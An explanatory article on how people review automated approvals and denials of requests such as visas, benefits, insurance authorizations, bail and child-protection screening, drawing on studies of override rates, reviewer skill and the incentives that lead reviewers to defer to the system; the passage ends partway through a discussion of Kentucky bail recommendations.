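# Human review of automated decisions that approve or deny requests, and why reviewers defer

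## What does it mean for a person to review an automated approval or denial?

In human review of automated decisions, a person confirms, changes or reverses what software has decided about someone's request. The request may be for a visa, an unemployment benefit, a loan, or a medical treatment that an insurer has to agree to pay for. The software, usually called an automated decision system, approves, denies, scores or flags the request, and its output may be final or only advice. A reviewer is anyone who can confirm or change that output, before or after it takes effect, and is usually a front-line worker who handles individual cases, such as a caseworker, clerk, nurse or visa officer.

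Agencies and companies count on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. Whether they do depends first on which requests reach them and when, and then on their attention and incentives.

### One request, from submission to audit

Canada's visitor visas are a useful example because the immigration department (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, or IRCC) publishes a fair amount about the software that sorts applications. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the steps for a closely related permit, the visitor record, and its *Uses of technology across the department* lists the same process for visitor visas from overseas. If a file looks routine, meaning that an officer would very likely approve it, the tool approves the applicant's eligibility. Otherwise an officer does a full manual review. In both cases an officer then runs the security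 and criminal checks and makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. The tool never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

The officers don't know the visa system's triage rules or the result of its analysis, according to the department's own impact assessment, which Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Is This Not Enough?*.

Suppose the officer refuses. The applicant gets written reasons and can ask the department to reconsider, according to its reply in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The immigration lawyers in the same article say that an applicant has no formal way to challenge the sorting itself, and that for most refused clients the only real route left is the Federal Court, which is expensive. The written reasons may not give much to argue with either. Das and colleagues quote a Reddit post about a man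 who wanted a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, declared C$1,500, and got a refusal that called his finances insufficient. (Reddit posts are no representative sample, and only about 5% of those collected dealt specifically with these visas.)

Finally, a supervisor, inspector or funder may audit past decisions, with possible consequences for whoever made them. The Canadian impact assessment describes audit trails and a log of overrides, though much of that material is not public.

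### Four places to put the person

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a simple test for a person's role in an automated decision. The person is a gate if no decision can take effect without their contribution, and a switch if decisions take effect by default and the person can only stop or change them. Someone whose signature is required is a gate, even if they sign routinely. The law uses different terms, such as "based solely on automated processing" in the European rule, but this causal test is enough to distinguish four arrangements.

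**The person decides after seeing a recommendation.** Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky who already had a predicted risk for each defendant. From June 2011, they also had a recommendation to set no money bail when that risk was low or moderate. The same prediction can fit many different recommendations, but studies of "the algorithm" often don't distinguish the two.

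**A person signs off only on denials.** Approvals go out without human review. Canada's electronic travel authorization comes close to this, since the software can give final approval to some applications but cannot refuse any.

**The person hears appeals.** The reviewer looks at a decision only if the applicant challenges it. Appeals fit a little awkwardly into Baum and Laux's scheme, which separates intervention before a decision takes effect from later review that improves future decisions. A successful appeal happens later but still changes the original decision.

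**The machine checks the person's decision.** *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes software that looks for potential errors in an unemployment-benefit adjudicator's draft. This software is an automated reviewer, and newer automated reviewers are often large language models. Martin and colleagues place it towards the low-influence end of their range, well below software that drafts a preliminary decision for a human to review. That placement is a judgment, not a measurement, and it would be wrong if adjudicators deferred to every warning.

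One request can pass through several kinds of human review. Even reviewers in the same position may work quite differently. Baum and Laux point out that one may form a judgment independently of the system while another forms it through the system. Canadian officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook that condenses a long application into a simplified view. The department insists that Chinook makes no decisions, while lawyers object that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version instead of the full file. Both can be true, since an officer can have real power to approve or deny an application but know the case only through Chinook's summary.

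### Ten thousand invented requests

Some made-up numbers help to keep the arrangements apart. An invented office receives 10,000 requests in a year. Its software approves 8,000, and 400 of those go to people who do not qualify: these are wrong approvals. It denies 2,000, and 500 of those come from people who do qualify: these are wrong denials. So the software errs 900 times, on 5% of its approvals and 25% of its denials. (For the last row of the table, suppose that staff made the same 10,000 decisions and the same mistakes.)

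| Arrangement | Files the reviewer sees | Wrong approvals within reach | Wrong denials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides with a recommendation in view | 10,000 | 400 | 500 |
| Person signs off on denials only | 2,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Person hears appeals | Denials that applicants contest | 0 | Only those contested |
| Machine checks the person's decision | Up to 10,000 | Up to 400 | Up to 500 |

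If a flawless reviewer read every denial, she would reverse 500 and uphold 1,500, but all 400 of the office's wrong approvals would stand because nobody reviewed those files. Giving her more training would not reduce that number.

When reviewers see only the denials that people appeal, much depends on who appeals. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people, doctors often need the insurer's consent before they treat. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million full or partial denials that year, of which 11.5% were appealed. At that rate, the invented office would hear 230 appeals. If people appeal right and wrong denials equally often, about 58 of the 500 wrong denials reach a reviewer. In the best case, where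 all 230 appeals are against wrong denials, reviewers still don't see the other 270.

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of appealed denials at least in part, but that doesn't show how many of the millions of unappealed denials were wrong. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that a reversal may only mean that the original request lacked a document. Reversals were less common in KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which covers bills submitted after treatment under plans sold on HealthCare.gov. Consumers in those plans appealed fewer than 1% of about 85 million denied in-network claims, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed. The lack of an appeal doesn't show that a denial was right, since only 40% of consumers in a 2023 survey that KFF cites believed they had a legal right to an outside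 appeal.

### What an office never finds out

A real office has to discover its errors, because the right answers aren't given as they are in the invented one. It discovers the two kinds of error in different ways.

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where the outcome is visible for only some decisions. Bail decisions have the same problem because, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), re-arrest and failure to appear in court are observed only among defendants released on bail. So an office that learns from outcomes will notice some of its wrong approvals, such as loans that default, but none of its wrong denials. An office that learns from complaints will notice some wrong denials but few of its wrong approvals, since hardly anyone complains about getting what they asked for.

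As a remedy, Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly check a random sample of the software's outputs. In the invented office, a random sample of 400 approvals would contain about 20 wrong ones. Similarly, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a parliamentary briefing, says that the Canadian department sends a certain percentage of the applications its system would approve to full human review.

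But check them against what? The Canadian department tests whether its tools' results match those of full human review, and it derived some of the rules from officers' past decisions. A wrong approval, by that yardstick, is one that an officer would have decided differently. Officers and caseworkers make mistakes of their own. Martin and colleagues report that nearly half of the 2022 denials in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, involved either an incorrect human decision or a lack of proper notice. (That figure mixes wrong outcomes with faulty procedure, so it does not mean that half of those people qualified.)

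### Routing comes before review

Now suppose the invented office doesn't allow its software to deny requests. The software approves 5,000 easy requests and sends the other 5,000 to staff, who approve 3,000 and deny 2,000. The totals are the same as before, but a person now makes every denial. The software still determines which requests are at risk of denial, because it approves half of them outright and staff deny 40% of the rest.

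This is roughly how the Canadian system works. IRCC says officers go on to approve most of the applications that the tool does not. US insurers defend their software in similar terms. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, an executive responds that the technology "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway", though the executive is not a neutral party, because their firm handles billing for hospitals.

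The way a file is routed may influence the judgment of the officer who gets it. One of the lawyers quoted in New Canadian Media argues that officers start to look for reasons to refuse once the system has flagged a file as high-risk. She also says she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases, which fits the official account that officers don't see the analysis. Still, an officer who receives a file with eligibility undecided can guess that the tool did not clear it, though the guess will sometimes be wrong because some files are redirected as a check. New Canadian Media found no independent review of whether the triage produces uneven outcomes, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

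Routing would matter even if officers ignored it, because officers also make wrong denials, and they can only do so in the files they receive. Two applicants with equally good cases therefore face different odds of a wrong denial if one falls just inside the "routine" category and the other just outside it.

### Agreeing, deferring and overriding

Discretion is the freedom a rule or employer gives staff to decide a case on its own facts. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's output. Deference means accepting the output, or an earlier decision, because of its source rather than because the reviewer's own check supports it.

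Deference is hard to detect from a reviewer's decisions alone. In the invented office, a reviewer who signs all 2,000 denials without reading them is right 1,500 times, or 75% of the time. A colleague who studies each file and upholds the same 1,500 denials has agreed with the software on those files without deferring to it. The log would show the same decisions from both reviewers on those 1,500 files.

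Automation bias is a narrower idea than deference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People either miss a problem that the system failed to flag or act on its wrong advice. A reviewer might approve a request supported by a forged payslip because no warning appeared, or sign a mistaken denial despite contrary evidence in the file. A reviewer who spots the mistake but signs anyway to stay out of trouble is also deferring, but not because of automation bias, so better training in how to read the file would not help.

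The opposite failing is algorithm aversion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) defines it as discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms the human alternative. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) uses the term for any resistance to algorithms that demonstrably beat human judgment. This wider definition is more useful for reviewers because they may distrust a system before they see it make a mistake. Algorithm aversion is also a reason not to treat overrides as good in themselves. The invented software gets 9,100 requests right, and every override of one of those decisions adds an error.

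### How far bail resembles a request

Many of the best studies of people working with these systems concern bail hearings or the screening of child-protection reports. These decisions resemble decisions on requests, in that an official sees a score or a recommendation, picks between a few options, and can err in either direction. They are also made in similar haste. Albright describes bail decisions as taking minutes, and one of the Canadian lawyers cites internal department figures of under two minutes per temporary resident application.

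The differences matter more for some findings than for others. Families do not apply for child-protection investigations, and defendants cannot improve a risk score by sending in a missing document. Detaining a defendant hides what they would have done if released, just as denying a loan hides whether the applicant would have repaid it. In child protection, the lenient decision is the one that hides outcomes. *Ground(less) Truth* notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are seen only for cases that staff screen in for investigation. Judges also face publicity when someone they release commits a violent crime, while a clerk who wrongly grants a housing benefit mostly does not, so fear of a visible mistake probably influences decisions more in the bail studies than it would in a benefits office.

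The field experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* is a closer match because it took place in selective college admissions, where experts accept or reject applicants. But a selective college has a limited number of places, so admitting one applicant tends to take a place from another, while one person's entitlement to a benefit doesn't normally prevent someone else from receiving it.

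## How often do reviewers overturn the system, and are they right when they do?

An override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change. It's easy to calculate from any decision log, but it isn't enough to tell whether the review does any good.

The software in the invented office denies 2,000 requests a year, 500 of them wrongly. Suppose two reviewers each go through all the denials and overturn 200, so both have an override rate of 10%. The careful reviewer overturns 180 wrong denials and 20 correct ones, which cuts the number of mistakes from 500 to 340. The careless reviewer picks 200 files at random, so on average he overturns 50 wrong denials and 150 correct ones, which raises the number of mistakes to 600.

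The overturn rate is a little more informative to someone who knows how often the system errs, though real offices seldom do. If 500 of 2,000 denials are wrong, a perfect reviewer would overturn 25%. A reviewer who overturns 40% is reversing at least 300 correct denials, and one who overturns 1% is leaving at least 480 wrong ones in place.

It also matters how bad each kind of mistake is. The count above treats them as equal. If a wrong denial does three times as much harm as a wrong approval, the careless reviewer breaks even, because the harm he prevents in 50 files equals the harm he causes in 150. (Beyond that point the office would do better to approve everybody, which is an argument against the software's denials and hardly one for random review.)

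### Grading an override when the outcome is missing

To tell whether a real override was right, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. When a bail judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, researchers can't observe how that person would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) works around this problem with records from a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there receive a report on each defendant. It recommends release or detention and gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The study counts either event as misconduct.

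The first step is to separate skill from leniency. A strict judge may see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people, so the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened had the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest scores. Her effect on accuracy is then

Δ = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released at the same rate.

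A positive Δ means the judge's own judgment made things worse. If she ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does and disagrees only about how many to release, her Δ is zero no matter how often she overrides it.

The second step estimates the missing outcomes, since some of the people in the algorithm's 80% were in jail. Judges in this city work rotating shifts, so cases are assigned almost at random and each judge gets roughly the same mix of defendants. If one judge releases everyone with a low score, her cases show how that whole group behaves on release, including the sort of people her colleagues detain. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate and extend the line to a release rate of 100%.

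That extension is an assumption, though a fairly mild one here, because many judges release nearly everyone at most score levels, so the line only has to be extended a little. When the researchers instead extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and used best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

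The main estimate, 90%, comes from 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, but 54% of those to detain and only 12% of those to release. How much these judges appear to defer to the algorithm therefore depends on which type of recommendation is examined.

At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, while 10% beat the algorithm. Luck doesn't explain the differences between judges, because their results in the first half of their cases predict their results in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64).

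The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share of judges could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The 90% estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points, and it still appears in the version of the paper published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, but the estimate for releasing everybody is 14.7%. Judges released 83% of defendants, so these figures imply that the people who stayed in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%, which would mean the city was jailing the safer people. That may not be true, because the 14.7% has a margin of error, and at the top of it the rate for the jailed group rises to around 20%. But it is plausible, because the jailed group includes people who couldn't pay the bail a judge had set, whether or not they were dangerous.

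Some other legitimate aim is unlikely to explain the judges' decisions, because the law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also repeated the analysis with violent offences alone and with each offence weighted by its cost to society, and the results barely changed. The less accurate judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release.

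RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* similarly finds that judges who usually follow the recommendations release more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely do, with no difference in recidivism. When judges depart from a recommendation, it is often because they penalise criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool does. This suggests many overrides detain people for little gain in safety.

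### What set the better judges apart

Reviewers in the better group overrode the system about as often as the others, at the same points on the risk scale and for similar-looking defendants, so a supervisor could not have picked them out from the override log. Experience, gender, race, party and a law degree made no detectable difference to who was in the better group. The only background that did was police work, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

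The researchers called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise, even if the evidence about her was weak. Despite this generous definition, the high-skill group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm on average, and the low-skill group had 3.5 points more.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used facts that the algorithm didn't have. To test this, the researchers built a model of each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The two models did about equally well, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. So whatever else the high-skill judges noticed helped them, but the low-skill judges would have done better by following the model of their own decisions.

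Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, although the report had no information about what a defendant could afford. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on race.

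Low-skill and high-skill judges also reacted differently after hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another violent felony while on pretrial release. Such a case is alarming but has almost no bearing on the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points, while high-skill judges' rates didn't measurably change. The extra detentions would look like independent judgment in an override log, but they fell mostly on people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and misconduct among those released didn't noticeably fall.

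*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards. The online appendix lists 17 judges up for reelection in 2017 and 38 who were not. Misconduct changed little, so the closer agreement brought no visible gain. An auditor who treated low override rates as a sign of good practice would have rated these judges highest in the weeks before the election.

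### A broken score in Allegheny County

Reviewers did rather better in a case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the software, unlike the bail algorithm, was not working as designed.

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate, or "screen in". The tool uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20, which reflects how likely it is that a child will go into foster care or that someone will report the family again. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" screen-in, but staff can still screen it out if a supervisor approves.

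For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros where a family did have a record, so staff saw some scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and checked how staff had responded to the wrong ones. No ethics board would have allowed researchers to introduce these errors deliberately.

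Staff screened in, or sent for investigation, 66% of the reports with a mandatory label, so they overrode about a third of the labels even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They screened in 57% of the reports that had the label by mistake, a modest difference. But some of those reports presumably deserved an investigation anyway, since staff screened in about 45% of all reports.

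Staff did much better with scores that were too low. Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Staff did not entirely ignore the tool, although doing so would have produced much the same pattern. Before the launch, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they screened in 71%, while the overall rate stayed the same.

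The more serious limitation is that the study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the same tool would have produced with correct inputs. Staff could look up those inputs in the county's records, which they had learned to read before the tool existed. So the study shows that people can catch a data error when they have the correct data. It doesn't test whether they can outperform the tool when it works, which the bail study measured.

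De-Arteaga and colleagues have some evidence independent of the score. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those where the score had been too low, and for 15% of the others. Opening a case is another county employee's decision, not a direct record of harm to a child, but the difference suggests that staff were finding families with real problems.

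Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the top band. A plausible reason is that when the tool misses a conviction or an earlier report, a person can find something alarming in the file, but when it inflates a score, the person has to notice that nothing alarming is there, which is harder. This pattern may not be general. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland that people had miscalculated. Judges discounted the mistakenly harsh ones and were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

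### Smaller racial gaps

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same county over the tool's first two years. The screen-in rates for Black and white children differed by 9 percentage points with staff making the decisions, and would have differed by 20 points if the county had followed the scores mechanically.

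On its own, this result doesn't show that the overrides were good ones, although it is often the sort of result people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. Random overrides also shrink gaps, because they pull both groups' rates towards 50%. Reversing 27.5% of the tool's recommendations at random would also reduce a gap of 20 points to 9. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, part of a gap may be justified if children in one group are at greater risk.

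The staff seem to have done better than if they had overridden scores at random. They departed more often from scores that were wrong. The researchers also observed and interviewed staff, and found that they weighed the whole report and adjusted for things they knew the tool couldn't take into account.

The tool was still better than staff at predicting the outcomes its developers had trained it to predict. Cheng and colleagues respond that staff were aiming at different outcomes. This is a fair point, but reviewers who do badly on any measure can always say the same. It is somewhat persuasive in child protection, where a recent investigation of the same family, for example, may be a good reason not to start another, whatever the risk score. It is much less persuasive in the bail study, because the law there gives judges only one aim.

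### A score that appeared only in the morning

Neither Allegheny study compares staff who had the score with staff who lacked it during the same period. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, tried to make this comparison in a large county in the western United States, which introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Teams of up to three caseworkers and a facilitator discuss up to four reports there in each one-hour session. For technical reasons, the score could appear only in morning sessions.

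The effects were small. According to the paper, teams with access to the score screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the reports they did screen in to a gentler, less formal assessment. They treated high-risk reports much as before. The effects also faded, even though facilitators seem to have consulted the score more over time. Perhaps the teams had already learned what they could from the score, or perhaps they looked at it without changing their decisions.

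This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The study draws on about 130,000 records, one for each child in each report, but its main regressions use 6,845. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon sessions changed after the tool was introduced. According to the paper's limitations section, that comparison was impossible because the timestamps were too unreliable to tell morning sessions from afternoon ones across the whole period.

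The sessions also differed in ways that are hard to attribute to the score. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. In the raw figures, teams that used the tool screened in more children than teams that didn't, but in the regressions they screened in fewer. With the fullest set of controls, the extra reductions for low-risk and medium-risk reports are about 7 points each, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so it is reasonable to read the effect as small and possibly zero.

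The study also tests the effect of the display itself. The screen shows a colour as well as a number, so two nearly identical reports can appear in different colours if they fall on either side of a cut-off. Most of the cut-offs made no difference, but crossing from orange to red raised both screen-ins and formal investigations, even though the county had never told staff that red meant "investigate". Crossing from "very low" to "low" risk unexpectedly reduced screen-ins. Explicit advice can have a larger effect. In Kentucky, Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

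The most useful evidence so far on whether children are better off comes from a randomised field trial by Grimon and Mills (2025), which Haim and Vaithianathan summarise. In a similar setting, hospitals reported fewer child injuries when agency staff had a predictive tool. Hospital records are a better measure than foster-care placements because the agency under study doesn't create them. But the trial compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't, so it can't show whether staff overrides improved on the tool's ranking.

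### Why the studies disagree

Hotline staff in Allegheny did well by departing from their algorithm, although most bail judges would do better not to override theirs. Several differences in working conditions could help explain this.

| | Bail judges | Allegheny hotline staff | Western county teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the score | Charge details, address, an officer's notes | The call itself and the county's records | The new allegation, earlier reports, criminal history |
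| Time and company | Usually decide alone, before a hearing of under five minutes | Caseworker assesses the report before running the tool, then a supervisor decides | About 15 minutes per report, as a group |
| State of the tool | Working | Some scores wrong | Working, but blind to the new allegation |
| Yardstick for a good decision | Missed court dates and new arrests | The corrected score, and whether a case was opened | Later removals and new reports |

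The most important difference is probably the information reviewers had. An override can improve on a working system only if the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks, or uses the same facts better. Hotline staff had the caller's account, which the tool lacked. The bail judges mostly had a one-sided report that they read before speaking to anyone, and its extra details misled many of them.

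The share of overrides that are right also depends on the quality of the tool. The careful reviewer in the invented office catches 36% of wrong denials and reverses about 1.3% of correct ones, so 90% of her overrides are right. Now suppose the office buys better software, and only 100 of the 2,000 denials are wrong. With the same skill, she reverses 36 wrong denials and about 25 correct ones, so only 59% of her overrides are right. Studies that judge reviewers by this share will therefore tend to understate their skill when the tool is good and overstate it when the tool is malfunctioning.

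Time and discussion are harder to assess, because none of these studies varied them. Haim and Vaithianathan think group discussion makes the score less likely to determine the decision. That seems plausible, but discussion may also be why the score had so little influence when it was right. Allegheny's caseworkers assess a report before they see the score, which could have helped them notice wrong scores. Their years of working without a score could have helped too. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

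Hiring resembles the approval of requests more than bail does. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode the software ended up with worse hires. But hiring, like bail, requires forecasting what someone will do. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish such forecasts from diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle already know the right answer.

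Decisions on requests can involve forecasts or matters of record. A loan officer judging whether a borrower will repay is making a forecast, so if she overrules a good credit model on instinct, she is in much the same position as the bail judges. But whether an applicant's income was below the limit in March is a matter of record. If the software has read a blank field as zero, a clerk who has the payslip can know that she is right to overrule it.

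## Why can agreeing with the system be safer for the reviewer than being right?

A clerk who sees that the software has misread a payslip may still sign the denial. If she approves the request and turns out to be wrong, her name is on an approval that the system advised against. A wrong denial is safer for her because she did what the system recommended, and often nobody finds out about the mistake.

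A little algebra shows how strong a reviewer's incentive to agree with the system can be. The numbers are invented and represent harm to the reviewer personally, which may have little to do with the harm to the applicant or the office.

### What an override costs the reviewer

Suppose the software recommends denial, and the reviewer has read the file and thinks the request is valid with probability p. A wrong approval costs her a, perhaps in criticism from her manager, and a wrong denial costs her d. A mistake made against the recommendation costs her an extra k, because people will ask why she ignored the system. An override also costs her e in paperwork, whether or not she is right. (A later audit is one source of k, and a form asking for written reasons is one source of e.)

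If she approves, she pays e for certain and a + k if the request is invalid, so her expected cost is (1 − p)(a + k) + e. If she denies, her expected cost is pd. Approving is therefore cheaper for her only if

p > (a + k + e) / (a + d + k).

With a = d = 1 and k = e = 0, the threshold is 0.5, so she does whatever she thinks is more likely to be right. Raising k to 2 and e to 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.8.

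If she judges odds well and thinks each of 100 files is 70% likely to be valid, approving them all would produce 30 mistakes and denying them all would produce 70, so the office should want her to approve. But approving would leave her worse off by 110 (30 mistakes at 3 each, plus 20 for the paperwork), while denying would leave her worse off by only 70, so she denies them.

However large k is, a reviewer who is certain that a request is valid will still approve it if there's no paperwork, because she doesn't think she's making a mistake. But if e is larger than d, the threshold is above 1, and she denies even requests that she knows are valid. So a long form may deter the clerk with the payslip from approving the request when fear of blame would not.

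Reputational cover protects a person from blame when a recommendation they followed turns out to be wrong. It lowers d in the formula. If following the recommendation halves the blame for a wrong denial, d falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 0.91.

When the system recommends approval, the same incentives push her towards approving. With a = d = 1, k = 2 and e = 0.2, she denies a request only if she thinks its chance of being valid is below 0.2. So when she puts that chance between 0.2 and 0.8, she follows the system's recommendation, whichever it is.

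A reviewer's caution alone, though, doesn't show what effect a recommendation has. If d is 0.25 and there are no extra costs, the threshold is also 0.8, with or without software. In practice d is often low, since wrong denials seldom come to light, as McKay points out in *Who decides?* (2025). To find out whether the recommendation matters, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it.

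### Deferring without fear

Reviewers also have reasons other than blame to follow a recommendation, the most obvious being that the system may be more accurate than they are. In the invented office, 75% of the software's denials are right, so a sensible reviewer starts by giving each denied request a 25% chance of being valid. To raise that to 50%, she needs evidence in the file that is three times as likely to appear in a valid request as in an invalid one. To reach 80%, the evidence has to be 12 times as likely, and to reach the threshold of about 91%, it has to be about 32 times as likely. She would have upheld many of the denials without any fear of blame, but fear makes her require much stronger evidence before she overturns one.

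Another reason is that checking takes effort. Suppose a thorough check would settle whether a request is valid. With d = 1 and e = 0.2, the check saves the reviewer 0.8 whenever it reveals a wrong denial, which happens in one file out of four, so it's worth 0.2 to her on average. If reputational cover halves d, the check is worth only 0.075. k drops out because she is certain by the time she decides. Effort and blame are therefore hard to separate in practice. A supervisor may think a reviewer who doesn't read the files is lazy, when she may have noticed that nobody will blame her for signing.

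### Recommendations as costly defaults

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a model that separates the information in a recommendation from its effect on how bad a mistake is for the person deciding. A designer chooses when a machine should recommend a "safe" or a "risky" action, and a person then makes the decision. Each has information the other lacks. For requests, denial is the safe action and approval is the risky one.

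The designer and the reviewer agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. But the reviewer suffers an additional loss from a mistake made against the recommendation, so the recommendation becomes a default that is risky to leave. If overriding requires no paperwork, the rule for when to approve against a recommendation to deny is the same as the one above.

Their simplest example gives the person and the machine a random number each, between 0 and 1. The request is invalid if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The person sees only her own number, and the machine recommends denial if its number is above 0.5. If both kinds of mistake cost 1, their formulas imply these error rates, as shares of all requests:

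| Situation | Wrong approvals | Wrong denials | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides alone | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Person sees the recommendation, with no extra cost | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Same, but a wrong approval against the recommendation costs an extra 2 | 3.9% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

The recommendation is still well worth having here, but the extra cost removes some of its benefit, entirely through wrong denials.

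McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation does more harm than having none. For example, a reviewer might be right 90% of the time on her own, while the software is right 70% of the time. If she is too afraid of a mistake to override the software unless she is certain, her accuracy could fall towards 70%. The distortion tends to be greatest in difficult cases, because a reviewer who is sure of the answer has no reason to fear a mistake.

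A reviewer may feel worse about a mistake made by overriding the system's recommendation than about one made by following it, for two possible reasons. One is institutional, such as a wish to avoid audits or a backlash. The other comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people measure results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point, the reviewer may feel worse about a mistaken override even if nobody ever checks her work.

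The best recommendation may therefore differ from the decision the machine should make if it were acting alone. If reviewers are too reluctant to override recommendations to deny, the designer should generally issue fewer of them. Giving no recommendation in uncertain cases can also help, so that reviewers use their own information.

The model assumes that people interpret their own information correctly, which is optimistic. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions than the algorithm at the same release rate. For judges like these, discouraging overrides might prevent more mistakes than it causes.

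### Kentucky keeps its scores and adds recommendations

The best evidence that recommendations themselves affect decisions comes from Albright's study of bail in Kentucky. Within 24 hours after a defendant was booked into jail, a court employee known as a pretrial officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge then decided on bail. The officer could also tell the judge whether a checklist had rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The checklist ran from 0 to 24 points, but judges heard only the risk level.

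In June 2011, a state law added a recommendation of lenient bail (release without having to post money) for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist and its cut-offs stayed the same.

The legislature was clearly asking judges to be more lenient. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. A recommendation matching their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, but the law covered scores below 14.

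Albright tests two theories of what such a recommendation does. One is that it only conveys information about risk, in which case it should have no effect, because judges already had the risk levels. The other is that it changes the consequences judges face for mistakes, in which case lenient bail should become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who releases someone who is then rearrested can now point out that she followed the law's recommendation. In McKay's article, Albright says some of the blame "may go to the legislature".

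The data cover about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. Lenient bail rose at every score from 0 to 13.

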